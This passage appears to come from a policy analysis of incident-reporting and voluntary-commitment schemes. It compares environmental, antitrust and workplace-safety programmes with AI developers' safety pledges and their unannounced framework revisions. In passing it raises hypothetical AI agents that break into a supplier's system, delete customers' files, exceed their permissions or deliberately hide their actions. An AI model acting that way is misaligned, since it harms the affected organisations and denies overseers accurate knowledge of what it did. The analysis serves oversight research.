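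Suppose a factory saved $80,000 by delaying a repair and would also face a $120,000 penalty. The factory would owe at most $80,000 if its regular audit found the problem, and up to $110,000 if an employee found it by chance. The EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000) explains that recovering the $80,000 stops companies from profiting at the expense of competitors that obeyed the law on time.

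The EPA gives a company 21 days to disclose a violation in writing. The period starts once anyone who works for the facility or acts on its behalf has an "objectively reasonable basis" for thinking that there may have been a violation. This definition of discovery is more precise than California's SB 53, which leaves "discovers" undefined. Under the EPA's definition, Tarn, the fictional developer, could not delay the start of the period by waiting for its lawyers to confirm a violation that its engineers already had good reason to suspect.

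The deadline was originally 10 days. FindLaw's *Environmental Law News Bulletin* quotes the agency as finding that 53 of the first 274 disclosures were late and about half of those met every other condition. A very short deadline can therefore exclude companies that are trying to cooperate. However, the agency's choice of 21 days doesn't show that New York's 72 hours are too short, because a delayed report about an AI agent inside someone else's network could have very different consequences from a delayed report about a leaking tank.

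Several of the other conditions would matter to an AI developer:

- The company must find the violation before the government or a third party probably would have. It is normally too late once an investigation has begun, a whistleblower has gone to the authorities or a citizens' group has announced that it will sue.
- It can't get the discount for a violation that it found through monitoring the law already requires. It can still get the discount if the law requires it to report a violation that it discovered voluntarily.
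- It must usually correct the problem within 60 days, repair any harm and take steps to prevent a repetition.
- The policy excludes violations that cause serious harm or may present an imminent danger, and repeated violations at the same site within three years.
- It also excludes violations of an existing settlement with the agency, since companies would otherwise have little reason to keep to one.

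If a company buys a factory, the 21 days begin when the new owner discovers the violation, but no earlier than the purchase. AI schemes need a similar rule for when a developer is sold. Otherwise, a buyer that finds an old incident in the logs might already have missed the deadline.

The agency also generally doesn't recommend criminal prosecution of a company that qualifies, though the Justice Department makes the final decision and individuals can still face charges. It handles secrecy differently from NASA. It normally publishes the agreements it reaches under the policy, and it opposes state laws that let companies keep environmental audits from investigators, because people harmed by pollution could lose access to evidence.

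### Who disclosed, and whether they improved

By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities under the EPA's disclosure policy. In an EPA survey, 88% of respondents that had used the policy said they would do so again. This result shows that users liked the policy, but not that their facilities became cleaner. The survey also left out companies that had considered disclosing and decided against it.

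*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compares violations that companies disclosed to the US Environmental Protection Agency with those the agency found itself. The disclosed violations tended to be minor, and many concerned record-keeping. A reporting scheme for AI incidents could have the same weakness. Developers might appear open by reporting many small errors, but not report the incident that would bring a lawsuit.

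*The consequences of environmental self-policing* (2007) used hazardous-waste enforcement records to study how facilities' disclosure of their own violations relates to inspections. Facilities that inspectors visited often were more likely to disclose, which is similar to Tamuz's result for aviation. Those that had disclosed a violation were less likely to be inspected later, and the drop was larger for facilities with poor compliance records. This is a little worrying, because a bad polluter could perhaps confess to something small and get less scrutiny of everything else.

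Whether firms that disclosed violations deserved less scrutiny depends on how they behaved afterward. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that firms that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. To address self-selection, Toffel and Short compared disclosers with similar facilities that had not disclosed, before and after the disclosures. This comparison can account only for differences that researchers can measure. If a factory disclosed because it had just hired a conscientious manager, the manager might explain both the disclosure and the improvement.

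In an earlier version of the paper, Toffel and Short separated facilities by their past records. Those with clean records had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and inspectors scrutinized them less. They found no such evidence for facilities with worse records. In the 2007 study, by contrast, poor performers had the larger reduction in inspections, though the two studies may have covered different inspectors and rules. Either way, a promise to improve by a company with a bad record seems to be weak evidence that it will.

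The most useful of these studies for AI is probably Short and Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010). It examines which US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act carried out their commitments to regulate themselves between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to do so when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

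Surveillance helped while explicit threats didn't. This may be because a company under threat promises whatever will make the threat go away, whereas a company that volunteers and knows inspectors will return has a reason to do the work. The White House accord puts companies under some of the same pressure but has no inspectors. The European code is closer to the conditions that worked, because the AI Office can ask for documents and evaluate models.

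### Being first to confess

The US Justice Department's leniency policy for cartels offers a much larger reward, but to far fewer participants. Under the version introduced in 1993, the first cartel member to confess and cooperate can avoid criminal prosecution. The second can still be prosecuted, though it may negotiate a lower fine. A company that has found signs of a cartel can ask for a "marker", which holds its place in line for a limited time while it finishes investigating. The European Commission also gives full immunity only to the first applicant, but offers later ones fine reductions of up to 50%.

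The policy takes advantage of distrust between companies. Suppose two companies each expect another $40 million from fixing prices and would each pay a $100 million fine if caught. If both stay silent, the authorities have a 20% chance of finding out, so each company can expect a net gain of $20 million. A company that confesses first gains nothing and pays nothing. If its partner confesses first, it pays $100 million and loses the future profits. In this example, a company does better to confess if it thinks its partner is more than about 17% likely to do so.

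A company that broke the law alone has no partner who might report first, so it would stay silent unless it thought the authorities had at least a 40% chance of catching it. First-filer rules are most effective when several parties know about the same wrongdoing.

The effect of leniency is hard to measure because nobody can count undiscovered cartels. Nathan Miller's *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) measured it indirectly, by modelling how the number of discovered cartels should change over time and comparing this with every cartel case the department had brought over a 20-year period. If leniency makes existing cartels easier to find, discoveries should jump soon after 1993. If it also discourages companies from forming new ones, discoveries should later fall below their old level, because there are fewer cartels to find. The data followed this pattern, and Miller estimated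 that leniency raised the detection rate by 62% and cut the rate at which cartels formed by 59%.

Self-selection is less of a problem here, because the policy applied to every cartel and Miller didn't compare companies that had signed up with others that hadn't. But he also had no comparison group without the policy, so another change in the mid-1990s, such as tougher sentencing, could account for some of the effect. Steffen Brenner's *An Empirical Study of the European Corporate Leniency Program* (2009) found that the first European programme shortened investigations by about a year and a half but had no clear deterrent effect.

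The basic difficulty with a first-filer rule for AI incidents is that rival developers usually don't know about each other's incidents. If one of Tarn's agents breaks into a supplier's system, a rival probably can't report it before Tarn does, but the supplier, an employee or an evaluator working in Tarn's offices could. A rule that gave Tarn leniency only if it reported before any of them would create some of the same fear that someone else will report first, and rewards for whistleblowers would increase that fear.

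Rewarding only the first report could also do harm. Cartel investigators want one member to provide evidence against the others, so they can turn down the second applicant. But if three developers find that their agents hide their actions in the same way, the second and third reports are valuable too, because they show that the problem isn't limited to one company. Developers that expected no reward for reporting second might keep quiet. A rule that rewards anyone who reports within a fixed time, as the FAA's and EPA's do, suits safety incidents better.

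Leniency also depends on a penalty severe enough that companies want to avoid it. The policy works for price-fixing in the United States, where offenders can go to prison, but the penalty for hiding an AI incident in California is at most $1 million. Customers can also still sue a company that confesses to a cartel. The fear of paying triple damages discouraged confessions, so in 2004 Congress reduced the amount that cooperating companies owe. Federal officials cannot offer AI developers similar protection on their own.

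### The trouble with comparing members and non-members

Studies of voluntary programmes must account for differences between the companies that join and those that don't. Suppose careful factories, which each have two accidents a year, join a safety programme, and careless ones, which each have six, stay out. A researcher who compared the two groups would conclude that the programme prevents four accidents per factory a year, even if it had no effect. Conversely, if the careless factories join because they need a better reputation, a useful programme can seem to cause accidents.

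Researchers often compare how much members and non-members changed. If both groups have one fewer accident per factory after a year, the programme probably made no difference. But this assumes that both groups would have changed at the same rate without the programme, and a company may join because it already plans to improve. A stricter method uses something that affects whether a company joins but should not otherwise affect its safety record. The best method is to choose at random which companies join, which few organisers of voluntary programmes would accept.

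In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public trust in chemical companies fell sharply. The US chemical industry's trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, accident prevention and other subjects. At first they did not need outside certification, and the association had no strong record of punishing those that ignored the codes.

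In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary environmental and safety program. They used the toxic emissions that factories must report to the EPA, adjusted for each company's size and line of business. Members were on average better known and dirtier than comparable non-members, so King and Lenox compared companies' improvement over time instead of their pollution levels. Members improved no faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly.

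A company could benefit somewhat from the programme's reputation without doing much of the work, which is the free riding that the formal models predict. The result could still be misleading if members had some unmeasured reason to improve slowly. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger addressed this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) by applying the stricter method to data from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

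The same two economists got a quite different result for accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they estimated that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of more than two-thirds. A plausible explanation is that an explosion is expensive for the company that suffers it, while neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution. If so, members would have had a self-interested reason to follow the safety codes but little reason to follow the others.

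The contrast suggests that voluntary AI commitments might work best when a developer's own customers would suffer the harm. A developer loses business if its agents delete customers' files, so it has good reason to adopt a rival's method for preventing that. It has less reason to pay for precautions when strangers would suffer most of the harm, as with a model that helps someone design a pathogen. In those cases, commitments without penalties may do no better than Responsible Care did on pollution.

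### Credit for what would have happened anyway

The EPA's 33/50 programme, launched in 1991, asked companies to cut their combined releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Joining was voluntary, companies set their own goals, and the main reward was public recognition. More than a thousand took part, and national releases reached the 50% target a year early.

That total probably overstates the programme's effect, because the agency measured the cuts from 1988, three years before the programme began, and included cuts by companies that never joined. Treaties and federal law were also already forcing companies to phase out two of the 17 chemicals because they damage the ozone layer.

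*EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon, 1999) compared chemical firms that joined the program with those that did not, adjusting for what made a firm likely to join. It found that participation significantly reduced chemical releases between 1991 and 1993. Participation also lowered firms' short-term returns, which suggests that the firms did real work.

Later researchers were more sceptical. When Gamper-Rabindran left out the two ozone-damaging chemicals in *Did the EPA's Voluntary Industrial Toxics Program Reduce Emissions?* (2006), the programme's apparent success in the chemical industry disappeared. Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna also concluded, in *Can Voluntary Pollution Prevention Programs Fulfill Their Promises?* (2007), that participants' emissions had mostly been falling independently of the programme. The evidence is mixed, and results depend heavily on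 which chemicals and years a study includes.

AI developers' promises need the same check, because a company can agree to an outside audit that it had already planned, or to publish a safety framework that the law will soon require. When the companies that signed the White House accord announce their internal teams, some of those teams will have existed before September. Observers would need to know what each company was doing before it signed, and a scheme could collect this information with the first filing.

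### When safe workplaces are the ones admitted

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety in the United States, has run its Voluntary Protection Programs since 1982. Workplaces apply, and OSHA reviews their safety systems on site. To enter the top level, they generally need injury rates below their industry's average. In return, OSHA exempts participants from routine inspections, though it still responds to complaints and serious accidents. It visits participants again every few years and can remove them from the programs.

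OSHA has often pointed out that participating sites have far fewer injuries than average. This is weak evidence that the programme prevents injuries, because sites need a low injury rate to join. Some sites may also have qualified after a few lucky years, in which case their rates would tend to rise later whatever the programme did.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009) that OSHA had not developed goals or measures to assess how well the programme worked. It also found weak records of what officials had done after deaths at participating sites. Some sites stayed in the programme although they no longer met its standards, so the power to remove participants evidently doesn't help much if nobody uses it.

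There is better evidence on the inspections that participants are excused from. California chooses some workplaces for inspection at random, which removes the problem of self-selection. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these workplaces with similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Inspections reduced injuries by about 9%, with no detectable loss of jobs. Excusing a participant from inspection therefore means more injuries unless its own safety system works at least as well. Officials should be careful about offering AI developers fewer tests as a reward for joining a scheme.

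### What outside checks and expulsion added

Expelling members that don't comply may change which companies apply. Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade-association programmes in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003). Responsible Care attracted the more polluting firms in its industry, while the forest and paper industry's programme, which had expelled members for not complying, attracted cleaner ones. With only four programmes, other differences between the industries could explain this result, but it makes sense that a company with something to hide would avoid a programme that might publicly expel it.

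Outside certification also seems to help. ISO 14001 is an international standard for how companies manage their effects on the environment, and a company must pass an outside audit to be certified. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied over 3,700 US facilities and found that certified facilities complied better with government rules, after accounting for their earlier compliance and what led them to seek certification. Responsible Care began requiring outside certification in the mid-2000s, after the period covered by the studies that found no reduction in pollution.

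How auditors are paid may matter as much as whether there are any. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The plants had to commission yearly pollution audits, and normally each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For a randomly selected group, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy.

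Under the normal system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually above it. The new arrangement cut these false passes by 80%, and the plants whose auditors had become more honest reduced their pollution. Neither result could come from better plants choosing better auditors, because assignment was random. However, the experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most.

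The White House accord lets each company choose its auditor, and California's SB 813 lets developers pay for their own verification. Both are closer to the system that failed in Gujarat. A cheap improvement would be for all signatories to pay into a small audit fund and for someone else to assign the auditors. Assigning them would be harder than in Gujarat because few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, but even with so few, an auditor would have less reason to please a company that couldn't drop it the next year.

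Expulsion would work less well for developers that join mainly to exchange warnings. If the Frontier Model Forum expelled a member for neglecting safety, that member would stop receiving warnings about new attacks, and its customers would be less safe. A scheme could avoid this by taking away the company's right to advertise membership while still sending it urgent warnings.

### Combining compulsory and voluntary reports

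*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by the working group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, draws on several of these systems. It recommends requiring AI developers to report incidents and letting the businesses and people who use their models report voluntarily. Relying on developers' goodwill is risky because they hold information that nobody else has. Users see harms that developers miss, but requiring millions of people to report would be impractical.

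Even mandatory reporting can leave information incomplete. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines. They think reporting works better when those who report share the regulator's interest in solving the problem, or when the law adds a safe harbour or another incentive. They also recommend starting with a narrow definition of an incident and widening it as officials learn, because an overly broad definition can produce so many trivial reports that serious cases are hard to find.

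Someone also has to read the reports. Running the US cybersecurity agency's compulsory reporting system could cost billions of dollars over ten years, though the expected benefits are much larger. New York's new AI office will start at a very different scale.

They also suggest that a developer could be exempt from some compulsory reporting if it tests its model sufficiently before release and publishes a summary. This suggestion is more doubtful. The exemption would encourage testing, but incident reports are most valuable when they reveal what the tests missed. If a developer tested carefully and still had an accident, regulators and other developers would badly want to learn from it.

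SB 53 broadly follows the group's main recommendation by requiring developers to report critical incidents and allowing members of the public to report them. Aviation instead divides reports by how serious the event was. The FAA's voluntary programme doesn't replace reports that other rules require, and NASA passes information about accidents and crimes to the authorities without removing names. People who report lesser events, where the main aim is to learn, get confidentiality and the waiver. The EPA similarly denies its discount when a violation causes serious harm.

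AI incident reporting could combine the two divisions. A developer would have to report an incident that caused harm, with no special protection, and could report a near-miss in confidence. The federal agencies' October guidance already invites voluntary reports of near-misses, but it lacks the waiver and the guarantee of anonymity that give a pilot a personal reason to file. The main difficulty would be deciding whether an incident caused harm or was a near-miss while the developer is still investigating. The FAA lets people file early and then withholds the protection if the event turns out to be an accident.

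### A few developers instead of thousands of factories

Some of these findings should apply to AI even though it has few leading developers. Surveillance made voluntary disclosure more likely in aviation and in hazardous-waste regulation, and made factories more likely to keep their promises. In each case, surveillance worked because a company or person expected someone else to notice, which doesn't require a large industry. An evaluator with employee-level access could have this effect on a single developer. So could a regulator that evaluates models itself, as the European AI Office can.

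Reports are much harder to anonymize when an industry has only a few companies. NASA can anonymize a report by removing the airline's name because hundreds of other flights might fit the description. If a published report said that a leading AI developer's agent had submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department, journalists would soon work out which of the handful of leading developers it was. A body that collects AI reports could publish the technique without the event, or wait and combine several cases, but other developers would then learn less or learn later.

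The small number of AI developers also makes averages from other industries less useful. Short and Toffel showed that facilities with poor records were less likely to follow through, but an average over many factories can't predict what Meta or xAI will do. If one chemical plant out of 3,000 ignored the rules, the industry's record hardly changed, whereas if one of six AI developers does, it may be the one with the most dangerous model. On the other hand, six large companies can watch one another more closely than thousands of manufacturers could.

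People in aviation learn from a steady supply of small errors, and this approach may carry over to AI better than one would expect. AI catastrophes are too rare to learn from in this way, but agents already carry out enormous numbers of tasks, so a developer could have thousands of minor cases to study. It is unclear whether these resemble the serious ones. Altitude errors are fairly obviously connected to mid-air collisions, but studying a model that exceeds its permissions by accident may teach engineers little about one that deliberately hides what it is doing.

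The rewards for reporting depend most on an established regulator. Offering reduced penalties does little to encourage reporting where no penalties exist, and pilots trust the FAA's promise partly because the agency has kept it for decades. According to the FAA, nobody has breached the system's confidentiality since NASA began running it. The US centre that tests AI models has no such record. It also has an informal channel to the White House, so a developer would have to consider who else might read its report.

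## Whether developers kept their earlier promises

AI developers also have a record, though a much shorter one than the chemical industry's. Sixteen companies made safety promises to the White House in 2023 and 2024, and twenty made others around an international summit in Seoul. Researchers have since compared the promises with what the companies published, and have traced how the companies' safety policies changed between versions.

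### What the companies promised

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments, three of which directly concern testing and information sharing. Companies promised to have their own staff and outside experts try to make each major new model misbehave, which is known as red-teaming. They promised to "work toward" sharing information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They also promised to publish a report on each significant new model, including its safety tests.

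Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made these commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, including Nvidia and IBM, and Apple followed in July 2024.

Some of the wording makes a broken promise hard to identify. A company that promised only to work toward something can take a long time to get there without clearly breaking its promise. For the first seven companies, the commitments that mention particular models cover only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with no way of measuring power. The companies also intend the commitments to last only until regulations cover substantially the same issues. California's law now requires reports on new models but not rewards for people who find flaws in them, so a company could argue that part of its promise has expired.

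The Seoul commitments of May 2024 had a clearer deadline. Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which reproduces the text, the framework would set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. The company would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

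Sixteen companies signed at first, including xAI, Mistral and China's Zhipu. Nvidia, Magic AI, MiniMax and 01.ai joined days before the deadline, as MLex (2025) reported.

The Seoul text is weaker on outside evaluation. Companies should consider independent evaluators' results "as appropriate" and explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess their models. A developer that involved no outsiders could keep the second promise by saying so. Neither the Seoul text nor the White House text includes a specific promise to report incidents, so the record on these promises is better evidence about testing than about incident reporting.

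### Scoring the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company stores its model weights securely. They then searched for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team discussed the disagreements.

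The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives two averages, 17% and 23%, and the scores it reports for individual companies fit the lower one. The next weakest commitment was encouraging outsiders to report flaws, for example by paying them. The average was 34%, and half the companies scored zero. This is surprising, because a company that offers such payments has good reason to advertise them.

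Scores on information sharing varied widely. All 16 companies got credit for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but only seven got credit for a forum that shares information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government. They got it for signing their 2024 agreements with the institute, so the score shows that they had arranged to share information but not how much they shared.

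The average probably overstates some companies' performance a little. Four of the 30 questions concern labelling AI-generated audio and images, and companies that make neither could get full marks on them. But some companies with low scores on model weights mostly don't develop models and may have had little to protect.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other companies averaged 41%. This is weak evidence that membership helps companies keep their promises, because the Forum admits only companies that already have a safety record.

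### How many frameworks, and how good

By December 2025, 12 developers had published safety frameworks after the Seoul summit. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) still counted 12 in September 2026. Twenty companies had made the Seoul commitments, so by that count at least eight had not published a framework 19 months after the deadline. The *AI Safety Index* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) urges two of the signatories, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), to publish full frameworks.

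Publishing a framework also demands fairly little of a developer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion from its competitors would have scored 54%, so companies could have avoided much of the shortfall, even if nuclear power is an unfair standard for such a young industry.

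These marks measure what companies promise in their frameworks, so a company could score badly and still keep all its promises. Vague promises lowered companies' marks, and they also make it difficult to tell whether the companies kept them. If Tarn, the fictional developer, promises that it "may consider" a pause, it can hardly break that promise. Under the Seoul text, outsiders were supposed to be able to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold, yet all 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Several arguably met the deadline but did not produce quite what they had promised.

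The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies in July 2026, using 37 indicators and a panel of seven reviewers. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The indicators include outside testing before release, incident reports to governments and the Seoul commitments, but they also cover subjects such as military use, so a poor overall grade doesn't mean that a company broke its promises.

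The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) scores 24 countries instead of companies. It found that 10 had relatively stable arrangements for disclosing safety information and recording developers' commitments, and that six had them for reporting incidents and near-misses. A country could be among the 10 even if none of its developers had ever reported on whether it was keeping its commitments, because only the top tier requires such reports. The count therefore shows where people could check promises more easily, but it is little evidence of how many companies kept them.

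### What the scores can miss

All these studies depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. In the study of the White House commitments, a zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have acted. The companies had never promised to make such evidence public, except in their commitment to publish reports on new models.

Suppose Tarn hires outside experts to attack its new model, fixes what they find and publishes nothing. Osk gives its outside testers two days, ignores their findings and publishes a page describing the testing programme. Tarn would score zero for external red-teaming and Osk would probably score one.

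Wang and colleagues used only the companies' own disclosures, leaving out leaks, journalism and outside analysis. They also gave credit for steps towards a commitment even if the company's other behaviour seemed to contradict it. The 53% figure could therefore overstate or understate how much the companies really did.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a company that explained exactly how it guards its model weights would help thieves. A low score on securing model weights is therefore weaker evidence of neglect than a low score on payments for reporting flaws. But on every question about model weights, at least one company had published enough to get credit, which suggests that the others could have disclosed more.

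The Future of Life Institute tried to fill the gaps by sending nine companies a survey on topics such as outside testing and the models they use internally. Five answered. Their answers add information that wasn't public, but it is self-reported.

The scores also don't show which actions companies would have taken without the promises, a problem shared by the EPA's 33/50 programme. Partly for this reason, Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did to fulfil each commitment six months after making it. Judging by press accounts, the September 2026 accord has no such reporting provision.

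### Four ways out of a promise

A company can stop keeping a voluntary promise in several ways, and some are much easier to notice than others.

| Kind of exit | What the developer does | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Open withdrawal | Announces that it no longer makes the promise | The change, and usually the reason |
| Rewriting | Keeps a promise on the subject but weakens it | The new wording, if they have both versions and compare them |
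| Silent lapse | Leaves the promise in place and stops carrying it out | A missing document, but often not a missing test or an unshared warning |
| Justified suspension | Stops for a good safety reason and later resumes | Often only what the developer or its testers disclose |

Meta's refusal to sign the European code doesn't belong in the table, because Meta never made that promise. The categories can overlap, since a company may announce one change to a policy and not mention others it made on the same day.

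### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's safety policy used to commit the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic no longer promised to stop if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company reasoned that stopping alone would achieve little while others continued, and could leave less careful developers in front.

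Anthropic made this withdrawal openly. Zhu notes that the company explained at length why it had loosened the commitments it had made on its own, and distinguished what it would do itself from what it recommended for the whole industry.

The argument has some force, since in Gan's model too a developer that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would. But slowing down alone still achieves something, and a promise to pause is most valuable when competition is close, which is when the new policy no longer requires a pause.

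Anthropic hasn't publicly left the Seoul commitments, but it is less clear whether it has also departed from them. They require a company not to develop or deploy a model if it can't keep the risks below its thresholds, and they make no exception for when rivals continue. A critic could say that Anthropic can't both keep this promise and reserve the right to continue. Anthropic could reply that the Seoul text lets companies' approaches "evolve" if they publish their reasons, as it did. But if that clause also lets companies change the promise itself, the commitments require little more than publishing an explanation.

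According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own. The second version of OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones, and OpenAI disclosed this in the list of changes. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models.

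Each of these clauses is understandable on its own, but together they could lower every developer's standards. Suppose Osk releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards. Tarn then relaxes its own because the danger already exists, and a third developer can cite both companies to justify doing the same. All three would then have weaker safeguards, though none would have broken a promise. Stelling and colleagues warn of this kind of collective weakening when companies measure risk against one another.

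Some companies have since made a different promise. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. Their condition was that several well-resourced companies in the United States, China and elsewhere stop together on terms everyone could verify. This condition fits Anthropic's argument about stopping alone, but the Future of Life Institute points out that the proposals don't define the core terms of a pause, such as its trigger. Until someone defines those terms, outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept such a promise.

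Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the institute's findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. That is broadly fair for promises to pause, but less so for promises to publish frameworks, because California's requirement that large developers publish them had by then been in force for six months.

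### Changes that companies didn't point out

Readers can see in the text that a company has rewritten a promise, but they may not look if the company's summary doesn't mention the change. Zhu measured how often summaries omit such changes by tracing individual commitments through 12 revisions of seven developers' frameworks. Zhu counted a change if it altered how a commitment bound the company, for example by replacing "will" with "may" or removing an outside tester. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

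Companies had published accounts of eight of the revisions, which contained 392 such changes. They left 30% of these changes out entirely and described another 34% vaguely, for instance by naming the type of commitment but not which way it had changed. They described only the remaining 36% clearly.

Across all 12 revisions, about 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies were also less likely to announce a weakening clearly than a strengthening. The 75% excludes 173 new commitments. If each of those counted as a strengthening, weakenings would be just under half of all changes. Some of the additions were substantial, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several developers added sections on manipulation and on models whose aims conflict with their makers'. But a new commitment doesn't necessarily make up for one that was weakened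 or removed, especially if the old one let outsiders check something.

OpenAI's first framework committed it to "continue to enable external research and government access". The second has only a clause that leaves outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion, and its list of 12 changes does not include this one. In August 2025, xAI weakened a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. It has published no account of any of its revisions.

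Anthropic's February revision contained unannounced changes as well as the announced one. In its account of the revision, Anthropic didn't explain that the commitments on security audits it removed had moved to a separate compliance document, or mention that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind said that it had "sharpened" its capability levels in a revision that removed a number from one of them. The old threshold for AI that speeds up AI research gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, which was the part that an outsider could most easily have checked. The new threshold refers only to "historical rates".

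A developer may continue a safety practice after weakening its promise to do so. OpenAI hired four outside evaluators in November 2026, long after it had made outside evaluation discretionary, and the Future of Life Institute rated it highest for risk assessment partly because of its outside testing. But OpenAI could now stop this testing without breaking its framework.

These omissions matter more because of the Seoul commitments. Signatories may change their approach, but they promised to be open about it and give their reasons. A vague summary might satisfy that promise, so the 30% of changes that companies never mentioned is a better measure of possible breaches than the 64% they failed to identify fully. xAI also signed the commitments, and its unexplained revisions are the clearest departure from them.

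Zhu's exact percentages should be read with some caution because Claude models, which Anthropic makes, did the first round of coding and later checks, and no person other than the author coded the changes independently. Two other Claude models recoded a sample. Under their coding, companies failed to fully identify 52% and 55% of the changes, compared with 58% under the author's coding. Most changes were weakenings under all three codings. The calculation leaves out five Anthropic revisions for which the company published a marked-up copy showing every edit, so it makes Anthropic look less open than it has been overall.

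A marked-up copy is the simplest remedy, though readers still have to work out which edits matter. California's law requires an explanation for a material change, which is different from a list of what changed. Companies left 60% of changes unidentified or only partly identified in the three revisions before the law took effect, and 67% in the five afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made no difference, but there is no sign yet of an improvement.

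Readers can compare versions only if the old ones remain available. Companies have changed the text of nine framework files while keeping the same web address or version label, though only two of the changes were material. Anthropic has also withdrawn three earlier versions of its compliance document, so readers can see its list of changes but can't check it against the originals.

### Late reports and missed deadlines

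Companies sometimes leave a promise in place but don't carry it out on time. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its first safety document on the model, a short model card, about three weeks later. Google said this was because the March release was experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report and said the model didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model.

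OpenAI's reason fits the wording of the 2023 commitments fairly well, since the commitments cover only models more powerful than the industry's best. Google's fits less well, because it had presented Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most intelligent model and the commitments make no exception for experimental releases. But they also set no deadline for a report, so Google could say it kept its promise three weeks late, or even that it wasn't late. By the time the report came out, people had been using the model for three weeks without the information it was supposed to give them.

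xAI set itself a date and missed it. It published a draft framework in February 2025, as the French summit began, and planned to release a revised version within three months. The revision came out in August.

Outsiders can easily tell when a promised document is late, but they will find it much harder to tell when a company stops giving outside testers enough time or stops warning its competitors about new attacks, because neither normally leaves a public trace. The public record on testing and information-sharing promises is therefore most useful where the developer also promised to publish something. Evaluators working inside a company could notice other lapses and, if they are free to do so, report them.

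### When stopping a test is reasonable

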